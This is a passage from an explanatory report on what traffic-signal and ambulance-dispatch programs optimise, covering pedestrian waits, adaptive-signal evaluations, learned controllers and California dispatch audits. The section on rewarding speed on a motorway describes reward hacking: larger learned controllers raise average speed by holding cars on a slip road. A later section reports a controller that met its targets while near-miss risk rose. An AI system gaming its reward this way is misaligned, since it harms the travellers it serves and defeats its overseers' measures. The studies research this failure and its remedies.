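This is the first term of Webster's formula with *x* set to zero, because pedestrians can set off together instead of queuing. It assumes that everyone obeys the signal.

| Cycle (seconds) | Walk signal (seconds) | Average wait (seconds) | Longest wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 21 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 36 | 80 |
| 120 | 10 | 50 | 110 |
| 120 | 20 | 42 | 100 |

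Halving a 120-second cycle cuts the average pedestrian's wait by about 30 seconds, while doubling the length of the walk signal cuts it by only about nine. SCOOT lengthens the cycle as traffic grows, so pedestrians wait longest when the roads are busiest. In a city centre, the pavements are often busy at those times too.

Part of the reason for this neglect is practical. *Comparison of the Performance of Hybrid Traffic Signal Patterns and Conventional Alternatives* (Montazeri, Errico and Pellecuer, 2022) says that even advanced adaptive systems had not considered pedestrians because data on them were expensive and slow to collect. A push button shows that somebody is waiting, but not how many people are. *Why won't Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?*, by the campaign group WalkSydney, complains that people on foot get no priority in Sydney because nobody counts them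 at junctions.

Drivers on quiet side roads can also be missing from the data. Hunt and colleagues thought it might not be worth installing detectors on approaches that never carry much traffic. Without detectors, the program has no measured queue to reduce on those approaches.

Bus passengers also lose out when a full bus counts as one vehicle. Cannell and Gardner point out that most passengers in the cities they wrote about travelled by bus and had less political influence than car owners.

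### What field evaluations measured

Hunt and colleagues tested SCOOT at 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry. In each city, cars drove sixteen fixed routes for about ten working days under SCOOT and for a similar period under fixed plans. SCOOT cut vehicle delay by an average of about 12%. The test was demanding because the fixed plans were up to date.

Later American evaluations gave very mixed results. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) covered eight main roads for the state's transport department. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) covered two main roads in Omaha, Nebraska.

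| | Pittsburgh | Florida | Omaha |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Surtrac | InSync and SynchroGreen | Intelight |
| Extent | Nine junctions | Eight main roads | Two main roads |
| Comparison | March and June 2012 | Before and after installation | Before installation and two stages after |
| Travel time | 26% shorter on the 12 busiest routes | 9% shorter on main roads | Longer on Dodge Street in the second stage, mostly by less than 10% |
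| Side streets | Not measured separately | Queues 17% longer | Delay worse in most comparisons |
| Pedestrian delay | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

In Pittsburgh, the time vehicles spent waiting also fell by 41%. Smith and colleagues, who had built the system, Surtrac, ran the trial themselves. They made only 13 rounds of test drives before the change and 13 after it, and had no comparison area to show what would have happened anyway. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, after the change, which should have made Surtrac's results look worse. Although waiting fell on average, only eight of the twelve routes improved in the morning rush, the afternoon rush and the evening.

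The old timings in Pittsburgh were probably easy to beat. Eight of the nine junctions had coordinated plans, about a year old, but used them only in the rush hours. The ninth ran a single plan that was not coordinated with the others. The largest cut in travel time, 33%, came at midday, when the old signals had no coordinated plan running. New fixed plans might have achieved some of this gain. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports similar improvements at nine more junctions, again compared with the existing signals.

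Omaha's adaptive system performed worse than well-timed fixed plans. The first stage brought no improvement on Dodge Street. The second was slightly better, but the city still switched the system off there in the afternoon peak. Side-street delay rose in most of the study's comparisons, but in the second stage it fell at most Dodge Street junctions during the peaks because cycles were shorter. The system was useful when traffic changed unexpectedly. When Covid-19 reduced traffic, the system shortened the cycles, which a fixed plan would not have done.

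Sharma and colleagues cite earlier findings that retiming fixed signals cuts delay by 13% to 37%, at a cost of up to $4,500 a junction. A city whose signal plans are years out of date can therefore expect a large improvement from either retiming or a new adaptive system. An evaluation that compares an adaptive system with outdated timings cannot show how much of the improvement comes from adaptive control rather than from updating the timings.

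Florida's results show most clearly that speeding up main roads disadvantaged drivers on side streets. Queues shortened by 16% on the main roads but lengthened by 17% on the side streets, although about as many vehicles got through from the side streets as before. If the main-road queues were longer to begin with, total queue length still fell, as the programs' designers intended. On Newberry Road in Gainesville, which had more than eight signals per mile, the system made traffic worse and the authorities removed it.

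Many evaluations would have missed the longer side-street queues. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, found that many report only the time to drive the main road from end to end. Other measurements require people at the kerb with stopwatches and clipboards, so samples are small. FHWA cites a Florida study whose side-street survey lasted 30 minutes.

More recent evidence from Pittsburgh includes effects on pedestrians, but it comes from a simulation. *Evaluating variations of advanced multimodal signal control strategies for urban corridors* (Knezevic, Vukojevic and Stevanovic, 2026) modelled five signals and three bus lines on Second Avenue, using traffic data from April 2024. It compared fixed timings with *actuated* signals, which are related to adaptive control but simpler. Actuated signals extend a green while vehicles keep arriving and can skip a side road with no demand. At peak times,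 coordinated actuated signals gave cars and buses the least delay, but fixed timings were best for pedestrians because the walk signal came round regularly. Off-peak, actuated signals that ran independently of their neighbours brought further benefits for buses and pedestrians.

### Priority for emergency vehicles

Hunt and colleagues mention that computerised signals can give priority to fire engines. Typically, the approaching vehicle requests priority by radio, or a roadside detector senses the vehicle. The controller ends any conflicting green, allows time for the junction to clear, and holds a green for the emergency vehicle until it has passed. An early request also lets the queue in front of the vehicle move off.

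The pedestrian formula roughly estimates the time that priority saves. At the junction in the first example, a fire engine that had to wait for green would lose an average of 27 seconds on the side road and 4 on the main road, even with no queue in front of it. The real saving is often smaller, because in many places crews are allowed to pass a red light with care. Priority makes the crossing safer there, because the crossing traffic has a red light and the crew does not have to edge out in front of it.

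Skipping a green for an ambulance delays other traffic more when the junction has less spare capacity. Suppose an ambulance on the main road would arrive just as the side road gets its green, and skipping that green saves the ambulance 20 seconds. Six vehicles arrive on the side road in each cycle, and a green lets through seven. After the skipped green, the queue has six extra vehicles, and each later cycle clears only one of them. The queue takes about eight minutes to recover, and the total added delay is 28 vehicle-minutes. With half the traffic, the next green would clear the extra vehicles, and the added delay would be 4 vehicle-minutes.

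After a priority request, coordinated signals also have to resynchronise with neighbouring signals, which causes a disruption similar to switching between timing plans. Hunt and colleagues report that even the best switching methods significantly increase delay, sometimes for two cycles or more.

A program that minimised vehicle delay would never add 28 minutes to other drivers' combined delay to save one vehicle 20 seconds, so emergency priority has to override the objective. The survival curve from Ontario shows why an authority might want that. Cutting a response from 8 minutes to 7 minutes 40 seconds raises the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest from 5.9% to 6.4%, or about one extra survivor for every 200 patients. Those 200 runs would delay other drivers by about 93 hours in total, which most people would surely accept. Giving an ambulance priority for a sprained ankle would cause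 the same delay for almost no benefit, so it makes sense to reserve priority for the most urgent calls.

### The engineers' case for vehicle delay

On a suburban road with few buses or pedestrians, vehicle delay is a good proxy for the time that everyone loses, and detectors can measure it every second. Reducing it also saves fuel and can pay for the equipment quickly. Hunt and colleagues cite surveys from the 1960s in which computerised signals were likely to recover their capital cost within a year. In Florida, the benefits were 5.4 times the costs, excluding any effect on crashes, though most of the benefits were time savings along the main roads. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports that SCOOT cut delays in London by an average of 12.8% across 600 junctions.

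Engineers also have a good reason to use long cycles in heavy traffic. If a junction loses 10 seconds per cycle, a 120-second cycle leaves 92% of the time for green and a 60-second cycle leaves 83%, so the shorter cycle has 9% less capacity. When demand is between those two capacities, the short cycle produces a queue that grows until the rush ends. The queue may block the junction behind it, trapping buses and ambulances as well as cars. The short cycle would reduce the wait for pedestrians but make many other people wait much longer.

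This argument supports protecting capacity more than it supports minimising delay. FHWA explains that once queues are growing, measured delay depends on how long it is measured, so minimising it works only in moderate traffic. In such traffic, engineers can usually shorten the cycle, and the case for making pedestrians wait is weaker.

### Counting people and limiting waits

Montazeri and colleagues use an average that includes both groups:

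*D = (d_veh V_veh + d_ped V_ped) / (V_veh + V_ped)*

Here *d* is the average delay and *V* the number of vehicles or pedestrians. Suppose 1,200 vehicles and 600 pedestrians use a junction each hour. Shortening its cycle from 120 seconds to 60 raises average vehicle delay from 30 seconds to 40 and cuts the pedestrians' average wait from 50 to 21.

| What counts as one | Average with 120-second cycle | Average with 60-second cycle |
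|---|---|---|
| A vehicle (pedestrians ignored) | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| A vehicle or a pedestrian | 36.8 | 33.6 |
| A person, with 1.5 people per vehicle | 35.1 | 35.2 |

Including pedestrians makes the short cycle better, but counting everyone inside the vehicles makes the two cycles almost equal. With a few full buses in the traffic, the long cycle would be better. Counting people is fairer than counting vehicles, but it does not always favour pedestrians.

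Many cities help bus passengers by giving buses priority instead of changing what the signals minimise. SCOOT can extend a green for an approaching bus, bring the next green forward or skip another stage. Jackman and Hutt report typical savings in London of about four seconds per bus at each junction. Bus delays fell by up to half where traffic was light, but only by 5% to 10% where the junction was nearly full, because engineers limit how much priority can add to congestion. Giving priority only to late buses delays other traffic less. In the London trials, engineers avoided skipping pedestrian stages.

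Minimising any average delay can still leave a few people waiting a long time. Ten pedestrians who each wait 12 seconds add as much to total delay as one who waits 120. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2017), in *A pedestrian hopping model and traffic light scheduling for pedestrian-vehicle mixed-flow networks*, propose a measure of "unhappiness" that grows exponentially with the wait. If the unhappiness from waiting *t* seconds were *e^(t/30)*, the ten short waits would total 15 and the single long one 55, so a program minimising total unhappiness would strongly favour the ten short waits. They tested this only in simulations, and assumed that the number of arriving pedestrians was known in advance.

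A maximum wait is simpler and needs no count of pedestrians. Cannell and Gardner recommend cycles of less than 90 seconds where many people cross. With a 10-second walk signal, this keeps every wait below 80 seconds. The same limit protects drivers on side roads if their stage comes up in every cycle and the queue clears. Because the limit is a constraint, it applies however heavy the traffic is on the main road, so engineers have to accept the loss of capacity.

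TRL took a more cautious approach with SCOOT. A version released around 2011 could lengthen the walk signal at crossings with many pedestrians. It could estimate demand from how soon somebody pressed the button after the last walk signal ended. To keep the cycle from getting longer, it let the junction become more saturated, which was worse for drivers. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History* lists a version 7 feature that sets the walk time according to the number of pedestrians. A longer walk signal helps a crowd get across, but it reduces the average wait much less than a shorter cycle would, as the table of waits shows.

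Xu and Levin's *Ped-MP*, published in 2024, brings pedestrians into max-pressure control. In simulations on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, it significantly reduced pedestrians' delay and travel time. However, it may reduce how much vehicle traffic the network can handle before queues start to grow.

Researchers have also tried pedestrian priority on real streets. NITC's *Pedestrian signal timing can be improved through control strategies at intersections* describes a program deployed in Mesa and Flagstaff, Arizona, and in Portland, Oregon. The program adjusts a signal's operation to current conditions, for example by letting it run independently of neighbouring signals when traffic is light enough. In before-and-after studies at the three sites, pedestrians waited less with the program in place.

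## Controllers that learn from a reward, 2018–2026

SCOOT and Surtrac set signal timings using methods that engineers wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, a program develops its own method by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical score (the *reward*), and adjusts itself so that actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. Marco Wiering published a version for traffic lights in 2000. By 2018 researchers were using neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

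People still choose the reward, so it has the same role as vehicle delay in Webster's formula. But a learning program can try far more ways of raising its score than an engineer would think of, including some that nobody wanted.

### State, action, reward and simulator

The learned rule that picks an action in each situation is a *policy*. Signals and ambulances need the same ingredients.

| | Traffic signals | Ambulances |
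|---|---|---|
| State (what the program observes) | Vehicles and pedestrians near each signal, and which lights are green | Open calls, and where the ambulances are |
| Action | Which movements get green next | Which ambulance to send, or where a free one should wait |
| Reward | Usually a penalty for waiting | Usually a penalty for response time |
| Simulator | A model of the street and its traffic | A model of the city with past or invented calls |

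The program maximises *r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is a discount factor just below 1. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a *γ* of 0.99 and ten-second steps, so a penalty ten minutes away counted a little over half as much as an immediate one. Looking ahead also matters for ambulances, because each dispatch affects cover for later calls.

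Researchers train these programs in simulators because early policies are close to random. Poudel and colleagues trained theirs on six million seconds, or about ten weeks, of simulated traffic.

### Rewarding speed on a motorway

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes tests of controllers that were deliberately given flawed rewards. In the best-known experiment, cars from a slip road join a busy motorway. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing when they get too close to the car in front. The learning program drives a few others. It observes the positions and speeds of the cars it drives and of those directly ahead and behind, and sets the acceleration of the cars it drives.

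In one study of cars merging onto a motorway, the true goal was short journey times with little acceleration, because acceleration wastes fuel. The researchers replaced journey time in the reward with a seemingly similar measure, the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. Average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

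Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 20 cars are on a five-mile stretch of motorway and one is waiting to join.

| | The car merges | The car waits an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 50 mph | 60 mph |
| Average speed of all 21 while the car merges or waits | 50 mph | 57 mph |
| Journey time of the 20 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Journey time of the one | 6 minutes | 65 minutes |
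| Average journey time | 6.0 minutes | 7.9 minutes |

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of at least a hundred. Behaviour changed abruptly, in what they call a *phase transition*, so tests on slightly smaller networks would have given little warning. One of the researchers then used the true scores to classify the speed-trained controllers, leaving out unclear cases, and judged 7 of 23 to be problematic, so the flawed reward did not always produce bad behaviour.

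Of nine flawed rewards tested in four kinds of simulation, including Covid restrictions and insulin dosing, five led to a worse true result, four of them abruptly. On the motorway, giving too little weight to acceleration did no harm, but measuring speed only near the merge did, and 9 of the 16 controllers with clear labels were problematic. Measuring only near the merge resembles the American evaluations that timed traffic only on the main road and missed the queues on side streets.

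The researchers also tried to detect bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a small controller they trusted. For the speed reward, three versions of the test ranked a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring journey times would have been a much better check, and it is easy to do in a simulator.

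The experiment shows that a proxy reward can work with a weak optimiser and fail with a stronger one. A road authority that tested a speed reward successfully on a small neural network and then installed a larger one could get a very different result. The researchers chose the reward to provoke this failure, so the experiment does not show that an authority would make the same mistake.

### The size of the damage, and a remedy

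Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran the motorway task again in *Correlated Proxies* and published scores for journey time, where closer to zero is better.

| Controller | True score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with the remedy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 |

The controller trained on speed scored about 25 times worse than the model of human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that speed seemed a sensible proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, here the model of human driving. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on such a proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy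 does.

Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between speed and the true goal in this task. The findings are compatible because Pan's team measured the correlation under the learning controllers rather than under human-like driving. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so their behaviour provides little evidence about what happens when a car does.

The remedy penalises a controller for straying into situations that are rare under the base policy. If *b* is the share of time the base policy spends in each combination of situation and action, and *p* is the new policy's share, the distance between them is *χ² = Σ(p − b)²/b*. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

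*true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]*

Both gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the slip road. If a new policy raises that to 2%, *χ²* is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If it raises the share to 50%, *χ²* is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed about three standard deviations to give the same guarantee. Training with the remedy therefore maximises the proxy reward minus *λ√χ²*, where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

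In the motorway task, the remedy improved on human-like driving by more than four-fifths as much as training on the true goal did. However, its score of −1.15 is for the best of several penalty strengths, and finding that strength required the true scores. A simpler and more common penalty, which compares only the actions and not the situations they lead to, did nearly as well in this task, at −1.33. It failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin task, where small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels.

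In theory, the penalty for departing from existing behaviour also excludes good new ideas along with bad ones, because *χ²* becomes infinite for any policy that does something human drivers never do. That may be acceptable on a road that already works tolerably, but the penalty would also tend to preserve any unfairness in the current timings.

### Pedestrians in the reward

Most learned signal controllers have used rewards based on vehicles, but some recent ones include pedestrians. Poudel and colleagues simulated Craver Road, a 750-metre street through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with one signalled junction and seven crossings between junctions. They estimated pedestrian numbers from the campus Wi-Fi records and vehicle numbers from 21 minutes of video. At the measured demand, 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles used the street each hour.

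The reward penalises long waits much more than short ones. For vehicles at a junction with four approaches, the penalty is *e^(NW/32)*, where *N* is the number waiting and *W* is the longest wait in seconds. With eight vehicles waiting, the penalty is about 20 if the longest wait is 12 seconds and about 400 if it is 24 seconds. A similar but separate penalty covers pedestrians.

In simulations with twice the measured demand, the learned controller cut average waits by up to 67% for pedestrians and 52% for vehicles compared with fixed signal timings. The table gives average waits in seconds.

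| | Fixed signals throughout | No signals at the seven crossings | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, measured demand | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Pedestrians, double demand | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Vehicles, measured demand | 31.3 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Vehicles, double demand | 42.6 | 25.9 | 20.5 |

The middle column is closest to the real street, where the seven crossings have no signals and drivers must give way. At today's demand, the learned controller would therefore save almost no one any time. Its advantage over the present layout is that pedestrians would cross on a protected signal. In the simulation without signals, conflicts over who should go first rose from 1.8 per run at half the measured demand to 28.1 at 2.5 times the measured demand.

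The fixed timings were also easy to beat. Each direction gets 90 seconds of green, so a full cycle takes more than three minutes. Even at double demand, Webster's formula gives a cycle of about 30 seconds, assuming a queue moves off at one vehicle every two seconds. Pedestrians need more time than that to cross both roads, but a much shorter fixed cycle would still have been possible. The learned controller changed the lights more than five times as often as the fixed plan, and some of its gain probably came from shorter cycles. Poudel and colleagues did not compare the controller with retimed signals or an adaptive system. They also reported average and total waits but not the longest waits, which their penalty was meant to limit.

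Chan, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested learned control against actuated signals, a harder baseline, in a simulation of a real Melbourne junction (*Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control*, 2026). The simulated pedestrians cross on red if they have waited too long and see a gap in the traffic. The reward penalises both delay and these illegal crossings.

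Letting pedestrians cross on red under the actuated signals cut their total delay by 22% at peak times, but nearly quadrupled the estimated cost of their near misses with vehicles. A reward based only on pedestrian delay would have rated this an improvement.

The next table gives results for one simulated peak hour. BDDQ-JDO is the team's proposed controller, and DDPG-JDO has the same goals but a different learning method. The near-miss cost is a monetary estimate of how likely and how severe a crash would have been.

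| | Actuated signals | BDDQ-JDO | DDPG-JDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal crossings | 194 | 78 | 53 |
| Pedestrian delay (hours, all pedestrians) | 15.9 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Vehicle delay (hours, all vehicles) | 22.0 | 24.0 | 9.9 |
| Pedestrian near-miss cost | 482 | 421 | 921 |
| Vehicle near-miss cost | 9,993 | 29,807 | 54,277 |

DDPG-JDO cut illegal crossings by 73% and delays by more than half, the two things its reward was meant to reduce, but the near-miss cost rose by 91% for pedestrians and more than fivefold for vehicles. Chan and colleagues attribute this type of result to heavy use of signal phases that give conflicting movements a green light at the same time. A pedestrian who crosses legally in front of a turning car is still in danger, so the number of illegal crossings is an incomplete measure of safety.

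The safety figures are much less certain than the delay figures. A few severe incidents account for most of the near-miss cost, which varied enormously across each controller's 500 simulated hours. BDDQ-JDO's 13% reduction in pedestrian near-miss cost is well within the range chance could produce, and DDPG-JDO's 91% increase is only just outside it. When the team simulated a crowd arriving for an event, DDPG-JDO had the lowest near-miss costs of any controller but 18% more vehicle delay than the actuated signals. The reductions in pedestrian delay and illegal crossings are more certain, since they appeared in all four traffic patterns the team tested.

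BDDQ-JDO reduced illegal crossings partly by giving pedestrians their own phase before they had waited long enough to take risks. It also gave the minor road just over half the green time in three of the four patterns, which a formula that shares green time in proportion to traffic would not do.

A second Melbourne paper, *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes the trade-off more explicit. A trained model forecasts safety and delay under different signal settings, and a separate procedure chooses among the settings according to stated priorities. This is predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. In a case study, the method substantially reduced the estimated risk to pedestrians and vehicles, with a moderate increase in delay. Engineers can see and change the priority given to pedestrians, which is hard to see when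 it is built into the weights of a single reward.

### Side streets and the choice of baseline

Singh, Subitha and Kavitha (2026), in *Beyond static snapshots*, added a fairness term to the reward to favour queues of similar length on all approaches. In a simulation of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, the variance of queue lengths, a measure of their unevenness, was 2.34 with the term and 15.67 without it. Average travel time was 158 seconds with the term and 163 without it, so there was no sign that the fairer result slowed drivers overall.

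In the same study, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. In Ingolstadt, the new controller cut average travel time by 45% compared with fixed timings, 28% compared with max-pressure control, and 11% compared with the best earlier learned controller. A city that already has good adaptive signals should expect a reduction much closer to the smaller figures.

### Learned ambulance positioning and dispatch

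Most learned ambulance programs have the same objective as the older models. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) describes a program that selects which ambulance to send and where each one goes after a job, to minimise mean response time.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* reports a small gain on the same measure. On data from Nashville and Seattle, its program cut the average response time by five seconds compared with the best previous method. On the Ontario survival curve, five seconds off an eight-minute response saves about one more patient in every 800 cardiac arrests. The program also made each decision about a thousand times faster, which may be the more useful advance because a dispatcher could get fresh advice on where to move ambulances after every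 call.

Learning can also produce rules that people can read. *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* used simulations of Auckland to train a classification tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a plan for alerting volunteers. The underlying mathematics supports two intuitive rules. Once a volunteer has accepted, the service should alert nobody else. Before that, it should alert another volunteer only if that person is close enough.

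There is still little work on fairness in learned dispatch. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review of ambulance models, found that 70 of 83 papers published since 2018 measured performance by time. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* covers 32 studies of dispatch, but found equity most clearly in models for locating urban and rural services.

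*OPTIC-ER* (2025) is one of the few learned dispatch systems whose designers set out to be fair. They built it for underserved African communities. Its reward for sending help from a given facility is:

*r = 1 − α(t − t_best)*

Here *t* is the travel time from the chosen facility, *t_best* is the shortest time from any facility, and *α* sets the size of the penalty. The designers consider this equitable because the penalty for a poor choice is the same everywhere. But if the nearest unit to a village is 40 minutes away and the program sends it, the reward is 1, the maximum. If a city patient could have had help in four minutes and gets it in six, the reward is lower, although the villager waited 34 minutes longer.

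The formula also scores each dispatch separately, without accounting for cover for the next call. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to send help from the nearest facility every time. The program already receives the travel time from each facility as part of its state, so sorting the facilities by travel time would earn a perfect score without any learning. Training with this reward can correct careless dispatching, but it cannot show that a district needs its own ambulance.

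*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) uses a measure that can detect such a gap. Its simulated city has 20 places where incidents are common and 99 where they are much rarer. The researchers put different penalties on slow responses in the two groups and compared average response times. Responses were slower in the quieter places under every weighting, but the gap was much wider when the reward made no correction for those places. A police force could use the weights to decide how much inequality to accept, much as planners can with the iso-elastic rule for ambulances.

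### What is known about live use

All the results for learned controllers in this section come from simulations, even those that used real street layouts or records of real calls. None of the studies reports a trial with drivers, pedestrians or patients. The field evidence for adaptive signals in Pittsburgh and ambulance advice in Flevoland concerns programs that do not use reinforcement learning, so it does not show how learned controllers perform outside simulation.

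Faulty data could be a serious problem on a real street, as it was in London's ambulance control room in 1992. Singh and colleagues simulated the failure of a fifth of the sensors in Ingolstadt. Average travel time rose by 25% under their learned controller, which was designed to cope with missing data, and by 62% under max-pressure control. That result is encouraging for their design, but travel time rose by 45% under the best earlier learned controller.

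Designers can keep some protections outside the reward. Poudel and colleagues limited their controller to combinations of lights they had judged safe, and a separate mechanism inserted a four-second yellow before each red. The controller could not violate these constraints to improve its score. But it could hold the same lights indefinitely by repeating an action, with only the penalty to discourage it. A city using such a controller could add a maximum red time for every approach and crossing, which would protect a lone pedestrian even if the reward were wrong.

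## What auditors found in American dispatch, 2021–2026

Researchers can test a learned controller in a simulator that records every vehicle's position and every caller's wait, but real dispatch centres often lack that information. Auditors in Oakland, San Diego and Sacramento, California, and in DeKalb County, Georgia, recently traced slow responses mostly to staffing, procedures, old boundaries and missing targets. None tested what a dispatch program was set to maximise.

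### Oakland's police beats

Oakland's police department divides the city into 35 patrol areas called beats and tries to put at least one officer in each on every shift. Staff did not know when the boundaries were last redrawn, according to the Oakland City Auditor's *Inadequate 9-1-1 Staffing and Outdated Beat Boundaries* (2025). The auditors examined calls from 2019 to 2024 but relied mainly on data from 2022, because many later records lack dispatch or arrival times.

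In 2022 the median response to Priority 1 calls, which involve an immediate threat to life, took nine minutes, with two minutes for a dispatcher to assign an officer and seven for travel. The wait for Priority 2 calls, which concern incidents that have just happened or that threaten property, depended heavily on where the caller was.

| 2022 | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Beats | 19 | 16 |
| Priority 1 calls | 23,733 | 27,911 |
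| Priority 2 calls | 61,481 | 61,724 |
| Priority 1 and 2 calls per beat | 4,485 | 5,602 |
| Median wait for a dispatcher to assign an officer, Priority 2 | 84 minutes | 203 minutes |

A Priority 1 call typically occupies an officer for 56 minutes and a Priority 2 call for 24. Using these figures and assuming one officer per beat, the auditors calculated that an officer in the east had almost 14 hours more work a week.

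A moderately higher workload can make waits much longer. In the simplest queueing model, one officer handles calls that arrive at random and vary in length. If the officer is busy a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait is *ρ/(1 − ρ)* times the length of an average job. With 24-minute jobs, callers wait an average of 96 minutes if the officer is busy 80% of the time and 216 minutes if the officer is busy 90% of the time, so an eighth more work more than doubles the wait. The model is only a rough guide to Oakland, where officers help one another and take urgent calls first.

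By the auditors' figures for typical job length, the two kinds of call took about 46,700 officer-hours in the west and 50,700 in the east. Giving the east 18 of the 35 beats would roughly equalise the work. The east would need more beats if its violent incidents, which often take several officers, were given more weight. Callers in the west would then wait longer, because the city would have no more officers than before. Equalising workloads could also make beats in the hills larger if calls are sparse there, and the hills already have the slowest Priority 1 responses.

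The boundaries matter partly because dispatchers need permission from commanders on both sides before sending an officer from one group of beats to another for a Priority 2 call. For a Priority 1 call, they can send any officer in the city. An idle officer in the west might therefore not help with a queue of Priority 2 calls in the east. The auditors describe this constraint, but none of their ten recommendations would relax it.

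The auditors recommended switching on the GPS equipment already in patrol cars, so that dispatchers could send the nearest officer to urgent calls. Dispatchers cannot see where officers are, and officers often leave their beats. The change could shorten the seven-minute trip to a Priority 1 call. It would do little for Priority 2 callers, who waited up to several hours before an officer set out, then a median of about nine minutes for the officer to arrive.

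Oakland also had no response-time targets for its officers. San Jose's police have a target for each stage of a call, including 30 seconds to assign an officer to a Priority 1 call and three and a half minutes for Priority 2. With targets like these, Oakland could see which stages take too long, but a citywide median could meet its target while people in the east of the city still waited much longer than people in the west.

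The police department agreed to adopt targets, review the beats and activate GPS. It gave a date of January 2027 for the beat review, which will follow a study of demand, and March 2026 for GPS, which may require negotiation with the officers' union. In its reply on targets, the department discussed only how quickly call takers answer the phone, for which California already has a standard.

In 2024 Oakland's call takers answered 54% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, against a target of 90%, and nearly a third of callers waited more than a minute. The medians for officers leave out this wait.

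Callers who speak little English face further delays. Calls with an interpreter lasted an average of 6 minutes 55 seconds in 2024, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds for all 911 calls. Hang-ups and misdials probably account for part of the gap, because they shorten the overall average and rarely involve an interpreter. Police call takers do not routinely keep the interpreter on the line when they transfer someone to the fire department, so the caller has to wait for another. Nobody knows how much longer these callers wait for an officer, because the dispatch system does not track them. The department replaced that system in 2024 but does not expect to add tracking in the foreseeable future.

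### San Diego sends the ambulance first

San Diego's fire crews go to the most serious medical emergencies because they often arrive before the ambulance. From 2013 to 2018, dispatchers alerted a fire crew and an ambulance together, as city auditors had recommended in 2012, and cancelled the fire crew if the call proved less serious. Since the fire department changed this procedure in fiscal 2019, dispatchers have sent the ambulance immediately and usually alerted a fire crew only after triage has put the call in Level 1, the most urgent category.

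In a pilot, the department found that the new procedure delayed fire crews by only five seconds. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *2026 High Risk Re-Review* (2026) estimates that the procedure delays the arrival of the first help by 58 seconds.

The auditors used Level 1 calls from fiscal 2023 to 2025 in which both a fire crew and an ambulance reached the patient. On average, the fire crew got its alert 1 minute 26 seconds after the ambulance. The average time from the first alert to the first arrival was 6 minutes 24 seconds under the current procedure. The auditors estimated that it would have been 5 minutes 26 seconds with simultaneous alerts.

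The time saved is smaller than the gap between alerts because the ambulance sometimes arrives before the fire crew. If the ambulance arrives after seven minutes and the fire crew after eight, alerting the crew 86 seconds earlier brings help only 26 seconds sooner.

The fire department's own estimate was 56 seconds. The auditors' figure assumes that the nearest crew would still have been free under the old procedure, which sent crews to many more calls. In the pilot, crews went to 33% fewer medical incidents. Dispatchers cancelled about 21% of fire crews' medical runs in the old procedure's last years, and 9% to 10% more recently. The department also says that crews had begun to wait after an alert to see whether it would be cancelled. Going back to the old procedure would therefore probably save less than 58 seconds, and the department is considering another pilot to measure the saving.

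Dispatchers face the same choice when they decide whether to send the nearest ambulance or keep it free for a more serious call. The English pilots of 2015 limited the risk with three short screening questions. San Diego's dispatchers can also send a fire crew at once if the call taker recognises that the patient needs one, and Los Angeles does so for certain types of call. The delay should therefore fall mainly on patients whose condition becomes clear only after more questions.

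The delay could be serious for those patients in cardiac arrest. On the Ontario curve, cutting a response from 6:24 to 5:26 raises the chance of survival from 8.7% to 10.9%, or about one more survivor for every 45 patients. But Level 1 also includes many other emergencies, and the auditors did not estimate deaths. Firehouse's *San Diego Firefighters Failed to Meet Response Time Goals* (2026) says the auditors found that the delays have probably caused many deaths, but that finding does not appear in their report.

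### A clock that starts after the delay

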